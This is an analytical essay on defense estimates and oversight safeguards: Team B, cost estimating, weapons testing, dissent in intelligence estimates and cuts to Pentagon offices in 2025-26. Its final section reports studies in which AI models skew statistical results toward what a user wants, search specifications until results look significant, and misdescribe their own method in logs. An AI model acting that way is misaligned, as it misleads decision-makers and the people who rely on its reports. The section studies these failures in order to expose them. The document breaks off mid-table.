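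Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, made a related objection to the inquiry itself, because he thought it was impossible to judge the quality of two arguments without asking which was correct. He complained that the agencies had confined their dissenters to "little footnotes" for years, and he wanted more teams competing, each making the best case it could. He also denied a suggestion that Pipes had written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data.

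Moynihan was right that a panel of dissenters can be useful, but a panel chosen for its pessimism can show only that a pessimistic case exists, not that it is the most likely one. Team B was asked only to show that such a case exists, but it wrote that "all the evidence points to" a Soviet commitment to world domination. No other panel had the same access and time to argue that the agencies were exaggerating the threat.

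Team B still has defenders. The introduction to NIPP's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a 2025 reprint of excerpts in a defense policy journal, credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. The editors kept the panel's statement that it had tried to be objective, but cut the sentence just before it, which disclosed that the organizers had picked the panel's members for their somber views.

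### Reasoning from missing evidence

The panel's main criticism was that the agencies were "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and Team B said the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders did too. It also said the agencies relied on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs, and neglected "soft" data, such as Soviet military writings. Team B argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

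In their 1977 review, the intelligence staff partly agreed with Team B. They upheld the charge of mirror-imaging and thought the agencies should have paid more attention to Soviet writings. They also found reasonable support for only about half of the comparisons between American and Soviet forces in the several recent estimates they checked. But they wrote that Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented". This judgment deserves some weight because the CIA's reviewers also criticized their own side. Their denial that policy had influenced the estimates is less credible, since they had an interest in that answer.

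After the 1972 treaty limited missile defenses, the Soviets could have spent the savings on offensive missiles. One of Team B's best arguments was that it found no sign in the estimates that the agencies had considered this. They should have, because in 1967 they had described missile defense as potentially the Soviets' most expensive new military program, and they had long said that military programs competed for funds. Team B saw a "strong circumstantial case" for political influence, although an oversight would also explain the omission.

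The panel made similar mistakes in the other direction. The agencies had concluded that the Soviets had little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Submarine hunters normally listen for their targets, but the Soviets were also researching other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or wake. Team B thought the Soviets had spent so much on this research that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that they might already have deployed one in secret, although the simpler explanation was that the research had failed.

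Team B treated the lack of a deployed system as a reason to suspect one, so it would have been worried whether or not the Soviets deployed anything. Failing to detect a secret system does not prove there isn't one, though, and Team B asked only for a thorough review by neutral scientists before anyone ruled one out.

Team B was more balanced on the Backfire bomber. The question was whether the plane was meant for targets in Europe and Asia or could also attack the United States. Team B listed the evidence for the shorter-range role: few tanker aircraft, little practice in refueling, short training flights and unsuitable bases. It replied that the planes had refueling probes, and that the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber despite a shorter unrefueled range. That was a fair point about capability. But on intent, Team B suggested that the plane's real purpose might not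 become clear until more were in service, which made it easy to discount the evidence for a shorter-range role.

The panel's reading of Soviet statements was even harder to test. The panel took aggressive statements to Soviet audiences at face value, on the reasonable ground that a dictatorship uses them to give orders. But it treated milder private statements to Westerners as attempts to influence foreign opinion. It also attributed past Soviet caution to military weakness and expected that caution to fade as Soviet forces grew. Under these rules, almost nothing the Soviets said or did could count as evidence of limited aims.

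Even the panel's members disagreed about what Soviet leaders wanted. At a meeting in September, Graham said the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and that deterrence was a secondary benefit. John Vogt, a retired Air Force general, thought they would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States hesitate.

The agencies soon accepted part of Team B's view. In an official estimate from about this time, which the State Department later printed, they agreed that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side should rely on its ability to destroy the other. But a country can reject that idea without expecting to win a nuclear war. The American war plan aimed mostly at military targets while officials spoke publicly of assured destruction, so a Soviet analyst using Team B's method might have concluded that Washington planned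 to win. In the mid-1980s, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, the agencies admitted that they generally did not know how the Soviets would evaluate their own forces.

### How the forecasts turned out

Team B said it was describing Soviet aims, not the chances of achieving them, so the later collapse of the Soviet Union does not refute its main argument. But it also made some specific forecasts, which can be compared with the agencies' own:

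| Source | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Team B, 1976 | Perhaps 500 Backfires built by early 1984 | The Soviets had 235 in 1984 |
| Team B, 1976 | The civilian economy was unlikely to constrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Spending on new weapons was almost flat from 1976 to 1981 |
| Team B, 1976 | The Soviets might have, or soon deploy, a way to find submarines without sound | In 1993 GAO found American submarines even harder to detect than generally believed |
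| Agencies, 1975 | Little chance of finding submarines in the open ocean within ten years | The same GAO finding supports this forecast |
| Agencies, 1975 | Soviet ICBMs would probably pose a major threat to Minuteman in the early 1980s | The agencies later found that they had overestimated Soviet accuracy |
| Agencies, before 1976 | Soviet military spending was 6–8 percent of national output | They raised the figure to 11–13 percent in 1976 |

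The figures for Backfires and weapons spending come from Cahn, who cites 1983 testimony by Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, for the spending trend. Flat spending fits badly with Team B's picture of a buildup that only technology and factory capacity would slow. It does not prove that civilian needs held the military back, because technical problems could have had the same effect.

Both sides could claim some support from the new estimate of Soviet military spending. A source who had seen the Soviet budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate. Team B took this as proof that the Soviets put the military first. But the agencies had learned only that the Soviets paid more for the tanks and missiles already counted, which meant a less efficient arms industry and a heavier burden on the economy.

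Some of the panel's fears about missile defense also look exaggerated. The panel thought mobile radars and interceptors, combined with Soviet antiaircraft missiles, could become a significant defense against American missiles, but according to Cahn this never happened. The CIA titled a 1991 report on one Soviet radar "Not as Capable as Previously Believed". George Keegan, the Air Force intelligence chief who briefed the panel, thought the Soviets were testing nuclear-powered beam weapons at a site in Kazakhstan, but they were testing rocket engines there.

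The accuracy panel's record complicates the Senate committee's praise. The panel had urged a higher estimate of Soviet accuracy, and the agencies later overestimated it, an error they corrected in 1985. The panel's review was courteous and constructive, but it contributed to that error, as did the missile tests of October 1977.

### Did Team B cause the buildup of the 1980s?

Cahn calls the Team B reports the "intellectual foundation" of the "window of vulnerability" and of the American buildup that began late in Carter's presidency and accelerated under Reagan. The best evidence for this is that many of the same people were involved in both. Nitze, Pipes and Van Cleave helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for more military spending. Pipes later joined Reagan's National Security Council staff, and Nitze also served in the administration.

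But Nitze and several allies had agreed to form the committee at a lunch in March 1976, two months before Bush approved Team B, and Nitze had published his force-exchange calculations that January. They would almost certainly have campaigned without Team B, although it let some of them say they had seen the secret evidence.

Prados thinks Team B mattered more through its effect on the intelligence agencies. In 1975 they called Soviet interest in nuclear superiority an "elusive question". In December 1976 they wrote in a new estimate that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war came. The CIA dissented from parts of this estimate, including its treatment of the Backfire bomber. The State Department's intelligence chief thought the estimate exaggerated the threat, while Keegan thought it still greatly understated the threat.

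Bush denied that Team B had put pressure on the estimators. In its review, the intelligence staff attributed the change to a gradual reappraisal of the evidence, and the agencies had indeed begun to take a more pessimistic view before Team B met. Team B probably strengthened the position of officials who already wanted a more pessimistic estimate, but its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

The link to spending is weaker still. By Cahn's own account, Carter's officials paid little attention to the reports. The missile tests of 1977 and the invasion of Afghanistan gave them other reasons to spend more. Neither Cahn nor Prados cites a budget request or weapons purchase that relied on Team B's findings.

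Exaggerated threats were also common where Team B had no direct role. In 1993 Eleanor Chelimsky of GAO told the Senate that a review of the $350 billion program to modernize American nuclear forces under Carter, Reagan and Bush had found systematic gaps between the evidence and official claims about the weapons' cost, their performance and the Soviet threat to them. John Glenn, the committee's chairman, said that the errors all favored buying more. William Perry, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, replied that the forecasts of the early 1980s had followed a long record of Soviet modernization, and that nobody could have foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's changes. That is a fair defense of forecasts for the late 1980s, but Soviet weapons spending had begun to slow almost a decade before Gorbachev took power.

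## Which institutional safeguards have worked?

Competing teams like Team B are temporary, and whoever appoints one can choose its members. Governments have also tried permanent safeguards, including field tests of weapons, offices that make their own estimates, and rules for checking models and recording dissent. Such a safeguard works if it changes an estimate or a decision, or if estimates become measurably more accurate after it starts.

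### Independent cost estimates

As Enthoven had complained, the services understated costs to get their weapons approved. In 1972 the Pentagon set up the Cost Analysis Improvement Group, a staff under the Secretary of Defense, to check the services' figures. In 1983 Congress required an independent estimate for major weapons, which the law defines as one from an office that the service buying the weapon does not supervise or control.

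*The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005) reports how far the cost of buying weapons rose above the estimate at the start of full development. McNicol had once chaired the cost group, and the team's employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, works for the Pentagon. The figures exclude inflation, changes in the number bought and some of the cost of features added later.

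| Start of full development | Programs | Average cost growth | Share with growth of at least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73, before independent estimates took effect | 15 | 30% | 40% |
| 1974–83 | 40 | 16% | 20% |
| 1984–92 | 57 | 16% | 19% |
| 1993–97 | 26 | 18% | 38% |

Average cost growth fell by nearly half. The first group has only 15 programs, though, and McNicol and colleagues acknowledge that the new process for reviewing the services' figures may have helped more than the independent estimates did. Tate, an analyst at the same institute, cites a study that found that reforms after mid-1969 did not significantly reduce cost growth. Large overruns became common again in the mid-1990s, just after the cost group gained staff and full responsibility for the estimates. McNicol and colleagues note that officials enforced realistic costing less strictly in those years.

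They also tested the estimates directly. Of 63 weapons that entered full development between 1985 and 1998, they could find the service's estimate, the independent estimate and the other data they needed for only 25. They called an estimate acceptable if the eventual cost was within 25 percent of it, because the Pentagon has to justify a program to Congress again when its unit cost grows by more than that.

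In 17 of the 25 cases, the independent estimate was within 10 percent of the service's, so officials probably did not discuss cost when they approved the program. McNicol and colleagues rated both estimates acceptable in 14 of the 17. That is a little generous, because only ten of those 14 programs stayed within the 25 percent limit. The researchers attributed the other four programs' large overruns to causes other than the estimates.

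In the remaining eight cases, the independent estimate was more than 10 percent higher than the service's. The service's figure proved too low in six of these cases, and the higher estimate was a false alarm in the other two. Four of the eight ratings depended on judgment because the data did not allow a proper calculation. McNicol and colleagues called their results "indicative, not definitive".

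Officials often disregarded the warnings. They funded five of the eight programs entirely at the service's figure. They restructured one program largely because of the independent estimate, used the estimate for part of another program's budget, and adopted the estimate in full for only one program.

The one program funded at the independent analysts' estimate still cost 20 to 25 percent more than that estimate, which was nearly double the service's own. If the service had estimated $1 billion, the independent estimate would have been nearly $2 billion and the final cost about $2.4 billion. This case does not support program managers who object that a higher estimate is self-fulfilling because people will spend whatever the budget allows.

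In 2009 Congress created the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), which descends from McNamara's Systems Analysis office and took over the independent estimates. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) defends CAPE's record to Congress. Median cost growth was 27 percent for programs that entered full development in the ten years before the 2009 law and 3 percent for those that did so in the following ten years. Cost overruns large enough to require a report to Congress fell from an average of 6.25 a year to 2.27.

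Some of the newer programs had been running for only a few years, so they had less time to go over budget. The median is also a poor measure of the few programs that cause most cost growth. In a larger set of 138 programs that McNicol and colleagues describe, 40 accounted for more than three-quarters of all cost growth. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites a GAO assessment in which 14 of 35 major programs accounted for projected increases of $50 billion. Even so, independent costing has stronger quantitative evidence than any other safeguard.

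### Operational testing

An operational test can expose a bad weapon in weeks, while an error in a cost estimate can take ten years to discover. In these tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee them and report the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress did so because the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an Army antiaircraft gun, had failed tests. The Senate approved the office 91 to 5.

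The Sergeant York is also the clearest success for operational testing. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it, because tests showed it was little better than the weapons the Army already had. The new office deserves only part of the credit, since it had barely begun work.

Nobody has before-and-after figures for testing like those for cost estimates. The director can't cancel a weapon and depends on the Secretary or Congress to act on bad results. But for decades the office's annual reports gave the Secretary, Congress and the public an account of each major weapon's defects that did not come from the service buying it.

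### Rival analysts for Congress

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the President's figures. CBO makes its own estimates of the cost of the Navy's long-term shipbuilding plans. In January 2025 it estimated that the latest plan would cost about $40 billion a year, 17 percent more than the Navy expected. Members of Congress can therefore see that the Navy's estimate may be too low. But the Navy has kept submitting lower figures despite years of higher estimates from CBO.

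GAO has had some influence on Pentagon analysis, although it took decades. GAO complained in 1980 that each service used its own assumptions to justify its budget, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledges that this was still true in the 1990s. From 2002 the Pentagon developed a common set of scenarios and assumptions, close to the shared framework that GAO had ranked highest. These took years to produce and were so detailed that they led to single answers instead of a range of choices. The Joint Staff withdrew the outdated scenarios in 2018, and joint analysis "atrophied".

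In 2019 GAO called for a new way to compare competing analyses. The Deputy Secretary of Defense set up a working group in 2021, partly in response. The group published a standard scenario that analysts can vary to see how much each assumption matters. In 2022, for the first time, it got every part of the department that does this kind of analysis to share its study plans for peer review. It is too early to know whether these changes in procedure have made the studies more accurate.

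GAO can't force the Pentagon to act. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies, and the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had addressed none of them by August 2026, though eight months is not long for rewriting policy.

### Rules for checking models

GAO also tried for years to get the Pentagon to check its models. *Advantages And Limitations Of Computer Simulation In Decisionmaking*, which GAO published in 1973, used questionnaires on 132 military models. Nobody had independently checked the input data for about a third of them. GAO recommended regular outside reviews, as well as reporting rules like the guidelines ORSA had written during its missile-defense inquiry. The Pentagon endorsed the principles but said its existing directives were adequate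 and new reporting requirements were unnecessary. It gave GAO much the same answer in 1979.

In GAO's *DOD Simulations* (1987), the auditors assessed three Army air-defense simulations on 14 factors, such as the quality of the data and how well the model matched the real world. They found that efforts to validate the results were weak. They made three recommendations, and GAO's follow-up shows what happened to each:

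| Recommendation | GAO's final status |
|---|---|
| Issue guidance on building, checking and reporting simulations | Implemented |
| Consider requiring a statement about validation with every result | Not implemented |
| Look into fixing the three simulations | Not implemented |

GAO closed the first recommendation as implemented when many Pentagon offices had acted on it or were doing so. The outcome of the third is less damning than it looks, because the Army had stopped using two of the models. But the Pentagon did not adopt the rule on validation statements, which would have helped officials who read a study and never see the model.

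Britain went further after an expensive mistake. In October 2012 the Department for Transport canceled its award of the West Coast rail franchise because officials had made errors in calculating how much money bidders had to guarantee. The department's own checks had missed the errors. It found them because Virgin, the losing bidder, had money at stake and took it to court, which forced the department to go back over its work to prepare its defense.

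Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's senior civil servant, reviewed the models that British departments relied on and reported in March 2013. He identified more than 500 "business critical" models, and recommended that each have a named senior official responsible for its quality and that departments publish lists of their models. The Aqua Book, the government's guide to producing and checking analysis, followed in 2015.

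Departments complied unevenly. The National Audit Office, Britain's counterpart to GAO, examined government modeling in January 2022 and found that guidance had improved but that departments' checks on their models were still weak in places. Many departments still had no up-to-date public list. The review changed how some departments work, but there is no good measure of whether their forecasts improved.

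### Dissent and the 2002 Iraq estimate

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq, American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons after about three weeks of work. Most of the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, writing that the evidence for an Iraqi nuclear program was not compelling. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had experts on enriching uranium, thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for that purpose, although it agreed that the program was restarting.

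The State Department was right about the nuclear program, and the Energy Department was right about the tubes, but their dissents did not change the estimate. The CIA's public version left out the State Department's objection and mentioned only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes. Members of Congress could read the secret version, but few reportedly did, and both houses authorized the war that month. Inspectors later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. No agency had disputed the basic finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so even a careful reader of the dissents would have believed it.

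In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the main judgments in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. Congress passed a reform law that year, and in 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued standards that require analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say when a judgment has changed. The Senate committee that examined Team B had recommended several of the same things in 1978.

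The agencies applied the standards in a late 2007 estimate on Iran. They reversed their 2005 position and judged that Iran had stopped work on nuclear weapons in 2003. They explained what they meant by words such as "probably" and printed the old and new conclusions side by side. The finding was awkward for President George W. Bush, who had been warning about Iran's program, so it is hard to see as advocacy for his policy. But new intelligence explains the reversal better than the new standards do. The standards have clarified how confident the agencies are, but it is harder to show that they have made the estimates more accurate.

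### The Pentagon's offices in late 2026

CAPE survived an attempt in the House to abolish it in 2023. The Biden administration opposed the move and called the office "the backbone of DOD's analytical workforce". The law still requires CAPE to conduct or approve independent estimates for major programs, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. CAPE issued a new edition of its handbook, the *DoD Cost Estimating Guide*, in 2025.

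The operational test office is much weaker than it was. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts of about 74 percent in its staff and nearly 80 percent in its budget. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the auditors found that the changes streamlined some work but left the remaining staff with more than they could handle, including weapons outside their expertise. A breakdown by GAO adds up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. (The letter from Senator Warren's office, citing another part of GAO's report, puts the original number at 126.)

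The office oversaw 265 programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the reduction to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. POGO, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, points out in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office dropped its testing oversight of the XM7, the Army's new rifle. Problems with the M16, an earlier Army rifle, were one reason Congress created the office.

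The services can also buy weapons through a faster process called the middle tier of acquisition. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts in February 2026. Its staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some tests.

By July 31, 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them. This worry is plausible for new reports but less so for old ones, which anyone could have copied years ago. POGO has posted its own archive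 of the reports.

The Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that compared American and foreign military strength over the long term, had less protection. Andrew Marshall ran the office, founded in 1973, for more than 40 years. The office's influence often depended on the Defense Secretary's priorities and relationship with its director, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025 and reassigned its civilian staff.

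Hegseth reportedly restored the office that October with a smaller budget and lower rank. But the OSD Historical Office's *Key Officials* (2026), dated June, lists Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both can be true if the office still exists but its director is no longer among the department's senior officials. CNAS (2025), a research center in Washington, had urged Hegseth to reconsider the closure. Because most of the office's work was secret and concerned events decades ahead, its defenders had no public record of accuracy to cite.

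### What the better safeguards share

Safeguards have worked better when the people running them had their own data and some way to make their findings known, and when events eventually showed whether those findings were right.

| Safeguard | Data | Who controls the money | Publication | Check against reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cost estimates | Contractors' actual costs | Secretary of Defense | Limited | The final bill |
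| Operational testing | Results of field tests | Secretary of Defense | Public annual reports until 2026 | The test itself |
| CBO and GAO | Partly the Pentagon's own | Congress | Routine | Sometimes, as with ship prices |
| Recorded dissent | Mostly what the majority used | Each agency's department | Rare at the time | Sometimes, years later |
| Model validation rules | Mostly the model owner's | The model's owner | Rare | Rare for models of war |

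Checking estimates against actual outcomes seems to matter most. A service that understates a price will eventually have to ask for more money, so the cost group could build up a record of how estimates compared with actual costs. A model of a war that never happens can't be checked this way, which limits how far the success of cost estimating can carry over to combat models, force-exchange calculations or judgments about an enemy's intentions.

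It also matters whether an office holds its own data. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the test office's data under a contract. When Hegseth ended contractor support, the staff had trouble getting at the data for about two months, so the office lacked much of the evidence it needed to use its legal right to judge weapons.

Separate funding protects CAPE and the test office only partly. They are independent of the Army, Navy and Air Force, but their money comes through the Secretary of Defense. They are therefore better placed to stop an Army gun that does not work than to question a project the Secretary wants. After the 2025 cuts, Congress passed a law requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department was not complying. The Secretary has much less power over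 CBO and GAO, but they can only advise.

### Delay, cost and capture

Hegseth argued in his memo that the test office's redundant work affected the department's ability to field weapons quickly (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). Testing does take time, and a late weapon can also lead to deaths, but the delay often starts elsewhere. In its latest annual review of weapons programs, GAO blamed late deliveries on immature technology (Bennet, 2026, *GAO Report*). In December 2025, GAO recommended bringing testers in earlier and having them test repeatedly during development, so that they find problems while these are still cheap to fix. In *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), GAO also suggested ways to make the Navy's operational testing faster and more useful without giving it up.

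The Pentagon also said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that, according to Warren and Norcross, the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk. The claimed saving is about 0.4 percent of that spending, so the tests would only have to prevent a little waste to be worth their cost. The two members of Congress asked who had calculated the saving and how. They wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganization. Without one, outsiders cannot check the $300 million figure.

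Capture, in which a watchdog comes to share the views of the people it watches, is harder to detect. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that the median gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' fell from 6.9 to 2.1 percent, and presents this as a sign of better estimating. That may be right, since the services have learned to correct their figures before CAPE's formal review. But two offices that share data and methods can also agree on the same wrong number, as the independent and service estimates did in at least three of the 17 cases where McNicol and colleagues found them close together. Telling the two explanations apart requires keeping both estimates and comparing them with the final cost. McNicol and colleagues recommended tracking cost disputes in this way. They could find the necessary records for only 25 of the 63 programs they started with.

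## How easily can AI be steered to a wanted conclusion?

A sponsor who disliked a study's conclusion used to have to find a second analyst or persuade the first one to change it. Either option took time, and the analyst might object. An AI agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and report what it finds. It can produce a statistical analysis in minutes for a dollar or two. A sponsor who dislikes the answer can change the instructions and run it again.

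Suppose a program office wants 200 new interceptors and asks an AI agent whether the country needs them. The office can word the question so that the answer it wants is obvious, or tell the agent that it works for people who believe in the program. It can choose which documents the agent reads and which scenario it assumes. It can run the analysis 20 times and keep the most favorable version, then have the agent write up a weak result in confident prose.

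A user does all of these things on purpose. A model may also favor its user's view without being asked to, which is called sycophancy, so even an office that is trying to be honest can get a flattering answer.

Researchers tested several of these routes in 2025 and 2026, but on civilian questions that came with data, such as hospital prices and attitudes to immigration. Squishy defense problems depend more on judgment, so a model is probably easier to steer on them.

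### Leading questions

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in a price rise of 7 to 10 percent in three departments and none in the other three, so they knew the right answer was an average rise of about 4 percent by the end of the period. They gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One prompt asked the model to "determine the effect" of mergers on prices. The other two began "I want to show" and named a conclusion, either that hospitals raised prices or that they did not. They also ran the test on a second version of the data, about retail stores, and collected 2,160 responses in total.

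The best models tended to give higher estimates when the user wanted to show a rise, and they gave estimates closer to zero when the user wanted to show no rise. The shift toward zero was strong in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, and the models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the ones whose estimates shifted most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several reasonable methods and infer what its user wants has more ways to produce that result.

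Fourteen models is a small sample for a claim about capable models in general. "I want to show" is also close to an instruction, and a user who asks for a one-sided brief and gets one has not been misled. But the estimates moved away from the true value, and a later reader has no way to know which question produced them.

### Roles and beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave their agents a belief instead of a goal. The agents studied four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, some agents' instructions described a researcher who held one view, while other agents' instructions described a researcher who held the opposite view. All the agents had the same data and the same instruction to analyze it rigorously. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 statistical models over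 ten rounds, and chose one to report.

The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged. When early models showed slightly lower support for welfare where there were more immigrants, an anti-immigration agent took this as the finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and looked for a model that would remove their effect. Pro-immigration agents also more often measured immigration by the flow of new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less often by the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones. Both sides favored models that suited their beliefs when choosing what to report.

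Each of these choices is normal in research, and reviewers mostly accepted them. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of them passed 31. The gap between the two sides' estimates on immigration was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analyzed the same data. The agents were somewhat less biased than people on this measure, and they were much cheaper to run.

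This result may already be out of date. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich repeated the immigration test in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), using the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. They counted a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

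Other experiments also suggest that a stated belief has less influence than an instruction. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran four Claude and Qwen models 4,946 times on three datasets, with five different prompts. Telling the agent to look for supporting evidence had a large effect on its conclusions, while describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most skeptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest for confirmation.

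A second AI model audited every run and rejected 57 percent of those under the strongest instruction and 21 percent of those under the skeptical one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts' results but did not eliminate it. Miao and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which leading language alone changed agents' estimates only modestly, and researchers had to prompt more explicitly to get inflated results. Telling a current model that it works for the Air Force may therefore affect its conclusions less than asking it to argue for the Air Force's position.

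### Selected documents and assumptions

An AI agent given a neutral question and with no bias of its own can still reach the sponsor's conclusion if the sponsor chose the files it reads. RAND's analysts had this problem during the missile gap, when they got their Soviet missile numbers from their sponsor, the Air Force.

Agents do not reliably notice missing data. In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-6-Luna survey data from only 16 of 46 countries, and there was no sign in the agents' logs that they had noticed. In early trials, when the documentation did not match the reduced data, agents noticed the mismatch and spent time trying to resolve it. So an agent may detect a gap if the remaining files refer to the missing ones, but a careful sponsor would remove those references too.

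Assumptions give the sponsor even more room to steer the result. American intelligence at various times put the accuracy (CEP) of Soviet missiles anywhere from 0.12 to 0.25 nautical miles. Suppose their reliability was between 70 and 80 percent, and they attacked 1,000 missile silos with two warheads per silo and a lethal radius of 0.20 nautical miles. The force-exchange calculation leaves about 100 silos under the most dangerous combination of accuracy and reliability, and about 560 under the least dangerous. An AI agent can calculate every combination in under a second and find a respectable source for whichever one the sponsor prefers.

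### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Searching for a model specification that gives the wanted result used to take up an analyst's time. With an AI agent, a sponsor can just repeat the run. If each run independently has a one-in-five chance of favoring the sponsor, the chance of at least one favorable result in 20 runs is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent.

| Independent runs | At least one favorable result, if each run has a 1-in-5 chance | If each run has a 1-in-20 chance |
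|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |
| 60 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each run, which took about 15 minutes. At that price, 20 runs cost about $34 and 60 cost about $100.

Runs of the same model on the same data are not really independent, so the table exaggerates what simple repetition can do. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 data on minimum wages and fast-food jobs, it chose the same analysis every time. A sponsor who wanted a different result from such a consistent model would have to change the prompt or the model, and that can work very well. *Large Language Model Hacking*, a 2025 study of models that label texts for researchers, tested hypotheses where no real difference existed and found that at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4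 percent of cases.

Agents also search for significant results within a single run. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of a job-support program with 2,000 participants, in which the program had no effect on anything. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. An analyst who picked one test in advance would report a significant effect about 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54 percent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna 98 percent.

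The data had nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured at two dates. Testing all 18 combinations would turn up at least one false effect about 60 percent of the time if the outcomes were unrelated, and less often if they were related. GPT-6-Luna's 98 percent is well above that, so it probably also tried different subgroups and control variables.

A reviewer who checked GPT-6-Luna's code would have found little wrong. When the researchers ran the same programs on new data that also contained no real effect, the programs gave false positives only 4 to 6 percent of the time, as they should. The mistake was to use the same data to choose the analysis and to test it. Nobody had told the agents to cheat. Offices often ask for compelling findings, so this kind of search could happen without anyone intending it.

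The agents were looking for strong results, which are not always the ones a client wants. In another test, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank told GPT-6-Luna they wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding" on immigration and support for welfare. The agent tried six survey questions, found a negative relationship in each and reported the clearest, a result such a client would be unlikely to want. It led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 reruns with this client and in 11 of 20 with a client who was against immigration.

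In its log, the agent called the extra tests a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". The researchers then reran it on random parts of the data. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 runs where that analysis looked at least as strong as before, and in 32 of 500 runs where it looked weaker. The result had influenced the choice, so an agent's account of its method is poor evidence that it did not search for a strong result.

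### Confident text and weak support

Instructions sometimes change an AI's conclusion while barely changing its numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policies had no clear effect on the agents' estimates or conclusions. The researchers then told the agents to select the results that best matched that hypothesis.

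| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to select |
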